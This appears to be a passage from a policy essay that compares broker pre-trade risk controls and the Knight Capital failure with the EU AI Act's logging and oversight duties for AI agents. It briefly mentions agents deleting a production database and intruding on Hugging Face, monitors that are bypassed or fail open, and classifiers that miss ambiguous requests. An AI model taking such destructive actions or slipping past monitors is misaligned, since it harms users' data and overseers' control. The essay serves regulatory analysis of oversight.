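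The SEC allows a discount for orders that are unlikely to go through. If the broker's records show that only 40% of such orders, by value, go through, the calculation becomes $600,000 + 0.4 × $450,000 = $780,000, and the software accepts the order. The broker has to keep checking that the 40% is accurate. If the true share rises to 90%, the same customer could end the day with $1,005,000 of shares even though nobody has changed the limit.

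If a customer trades on several exchanges at once, the broker can divide the credit limit among them, for example into $200,000 for each of five exchanges. Some of the credit is wasted because the broker can't move the unused part from one exchange to another, but each check can run without waiting for information from the other four. The same method would help the two support agents who each approved a $45 refund without counting the other's. A shop with a limit of $200 per customer could let each agent approve up to $100.

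The rule leaves the dollar amount to the broker, who has to choose a limit that suits the customer's business and finances and be able to explain the choice to the SEC. The SEC also suggests an alert when a customer gets close to the limit, so that the broker can act before the software rejects any orders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

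The fault was in SMARS, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It developed over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded, which had told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
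3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. On 1 August orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without the count, it kept sending small orders for customers whose orders were already complete.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second, covering more than 397 million shares. By the time Knight stopped the program, it had bought a net total of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and sold a net total of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

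From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent 97 warning emails to a group of employees, naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had acted on them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Different orders, meant for trading before the opening, had triggered the emails, but the cause was the same missed server.

These emails were more like log entries, since Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. Someone who understood the message would have had almost an hour and a half to disconnect the server, so this failure had little to do with the speed of trading.

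### The controls that Knight lacked

The SEC had required brokers to comply with parts of its rule since July 2011 and with all of it since the end of November 2011.

Knight checked orders mostly before they reached SMARS. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so they passed those checks. The error came afterwards, when SMARS multiplied the orders. A gateway has the same weakness when it approves a call to run a script but can't check what the script does. The SEC found that Knight needed a check at the last point before orders reached the market, such as one comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

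| Control | What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | A cap of 9.5% above or below the best current price | It did not apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, including the 212 |
| Position limit | $2 million for the account where the unwanted trades collected | No software blocked orders when the account passed the limit |
| Capital limit for the whole firm | No limit linked to an automatic block | There was nothing to trigger |
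| Monitoring screen | A display of positions, which employees watched | It showed trades only after they had happened, sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged on busy days |
| Incident procedure | None for problems of this kind | Employees tried to repair the system while it was still trading |

Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the $2 million position limit. If they had built up evenly, they would have passed the limit within the first second. Knight had already set a limit that could have prevented most of the damage, but had not connected it to the software that sent the orders.

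Senior employees noticed large positions on the monitoring screen when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well and made the problem worse. The SEC found that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is guidance of that kind.

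Knight had also reviewed its controls the year before, but it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight system had traded on test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send mistaken orders too, much as OpenAI closed one weakness in Artifactory and then restarted the evaluations.

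Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013). The company had already lost $460 million, so the fine probably gave other brokers little extra reason to check their systems.

The case shows that a legal duty to block orders doesn't guarantee a working block. It is poor evidence of how well the rule works when brokers follow it, because orders that a broker's software rejects seldom make the news.

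### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that serves a safety function in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database, so these duties would probably not have applied to the agent at PocketOS.

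Suppose a recruitment company uses an agent to read job applications, reject the weak ones and invite the other applicants to interviews. The EU AI Act classifies this use as high-risk. It calls the company that develops the agent the provider and the recruitment company the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its life | Nothing by itself |
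| 14 | Provider, through the system's design | People can override or reverse the system's decisions and halt it | An action, if someone intervenes in time |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Nothing by itself |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Later actions |

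The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page explains what the logs are for but specifies little about what they must contain. They have to help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and help both companies monitor it in use. For the recruitment agent, this probably means recording each rejection and the application it was based on. The article doesn't specify whether the log must include every tool call or the model's reasoning.

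The EU AI Act has more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough where people and AI work together. In the paper's view, many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible, what someone has delegated or whether anyone is exercising oversight, and a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't record these things. The Hugging Face intrusion supports the practical point, because a complete log of the agents' actions would not explain why the responders in June let the run continue. However, Article 12 refers only to "events", so it is unclear whether it requires records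 of responsibility, delegation and oversight.

The logs must be kept for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. For example, an applicant the agent rejected in January might learn in September that it had treated older applicants worse. If the recruitment company had kept its logs for only six months, it would no longer have the evidence.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. Reaching a safe state could require more than switching off the model, as it did when OpenAI stopped its agents in July.

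A stop button could have limited the losses at Knight, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database. The power to reverse a decision is more useful to the recruitment company, which can still invite a wrongly rejected applicant if the job is open. Both powers work only if somebody notices the mistake. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This concern is sensible, given how often testers approved dangerous commands in Claude Code.

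### When the duties begin

None of the duties in the table applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I.

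The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26, but it lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including those on logs and oversight, for products already covered by safety laws that give equivalent protection.

Many systems will be exempt at first. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. The recruitment company could therefore start using an agent in 2028 without the logs the Act otherwise requires, provided the developer had first sold that model before December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

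This exemption may not last long for AI agents, because developers often replace the underlying model within months. Whether a new model counts as a significant change in design will probably depend on how much it changes the agent's behaviour, and providers have an incentive to argue that it doesn't count.

The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the codes authorities will use to specify which kinds of system an outside body may assess. The code doesn't create any logging or blocking duties specific to agents.

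### Whether the Act requires a check before each action

No article requires a high-risk system to pass a check before each action.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring that an action wait for a check, in its rule on remote biometric identification. If such a system matches a face to a name, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. But people make the check, and it concerns what the deployer does with a match. The rule does not apply to the recruitment agent.

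One of the Act's recitals uses broader language, though recitals only explain the law and don't create duties by themselves. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in limits that the system can't override. Examples would include a gateway that rejects every payment above $10,000 and a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

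A provider might also need a blocking check to comply with Article 9, which requires it to reduce known risks through design as far as technically feasible. The developer of the recruitment agent might decide that the agent should hold every rejection until a person approves it. But that decision would depend on the developer's own risk assessment, while a broker has to install an automatic check whatever it concludes about the risks.

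### Why an order is easier to check than an agent's action

To apply a credit limit, a broker's software needs the price and size given in the order and the customer's running total from the broker's own records. It uses these to calculate an amount of money, which it can compare with the limit. An AI agent's command such as `delete volume 7f3a` contains no number that software could compare with a limit in this way, and its harm depends on context.

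Limits of this kind suit some agent actions, such as refunds, supplier payments and spending on cloud computers. Other actions, such as deleting files, only appear to fit. A limit of 1,000 deleted files would have stopped the alleged deletion of 48,000 files after about two seconds. But it would also have stopped many developers from clearing out temporary files, and it would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, which removed a single volume. The number of files deleted is a poor measure of harm, whereas the value of a customer's orders directly measures what the broker could owe.

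Even in stock trading, the rule requires a broker to block an order only when the broker can determine beforehand that it isn't allowed. A trader may manipulate a price through orders that are each within the limits, and an analyst may have to compare many of them to notice. The SEC therefore requires that surveillance staff receive trade reports immediately, but lets them look for fraud and manipulation afterwards. Many of an AI agent's harmful actions are more like manipulation than like an order of the wrong size.

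Stock trading also has an obvious place for the check, since investors reach an exchange through a broker. Agents don't have to act through a comparable intermediary, so a law that required companies to install gateways would leave many actions unchecked, as the guardscope test showed.

The nearest equivalent is probably the service that carries out the action, such as a bank or a storage provider like Railway, because it receives every request to its own systems, whatever route the agent takes. A legal duty on these services would not need to define an AI agent. The service would usually not know why the agent made the request, but it could reject payments over a limit or delay the permanent deletion of data, as Railway now does.

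### What records can do, and what only a block can do

Records make it possible to hold someone responsible. The SEC could establish when the first email went out at Knight, which kind of server the technician missed, and which limits were not connected to anything. Its order concludes that a written procedure for a second person to check the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight lost $460 million, and other brokers could learn from the order how to avoid a similar loss.

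Logs can also reveal harm that no check on a single action would find. If the recruitment agent rejects older applicants slightly more often than equally qualified younger ones, each rejection may look reasonable, and only a comparison of thousands of decisions would reveal the pattern. Many of the uses in Annex III involve decisions about people, where such discrimination is a major concern, so logging suits the AI Act better than it would have suited Knight's orders. Logging also avoids mistaken blocks, which in hiring could deny a suitable applicant an interview.

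But somebody has to read the logs, as Knight's 97 emails showed. The duty to monitor under Article 26 should help, although the Act sets no deadline for a deployer to notice a problem. Even a complete log would not have recovered the money Knight lost.

The best argument for making blocking checks compulsory is that much of the harm may fall on others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. A company deciding for itself whether to install a blocking check will weigh the interruptions against its own likely losses, but it has less reason to consider other people's losses. For example, the lack of monitors saved OpenAI some trouble during its evaluations, but Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion.

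A law can mandate a check much more easily than it can mandate that the check work well. The SEC's rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", and Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 believing that the company's controls complied. "Reasonable" would be even harder to define for an AI monitor. Claude Code's classifier did far worse on deliberately ambiguous requests than in Anthropic's own test, so a regulator would first have to decide which kind of test counts.

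Blocking legitimate actions by mistake would also be a problem. When the SEC proposed its rule, some firms warned that a check for duplicate orders would reject genuine ones, and the SEC let brokers adjust the check to each customer's usual trading. An agent's work varies more than most customers' trading, so its monitor would need more adjustment, and each adjustment could let a harmful action through.

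A law that required blocking would also have to specify what happens when the monitor is late. The SEC's rule is meant to keep bad orders from reaching the market, and a broker can't do that if its software releases orders before it finishes checking them. Copilot Studio by default lets an action proceed when the monitor is late, so it would presumably not meet a similar requirement.
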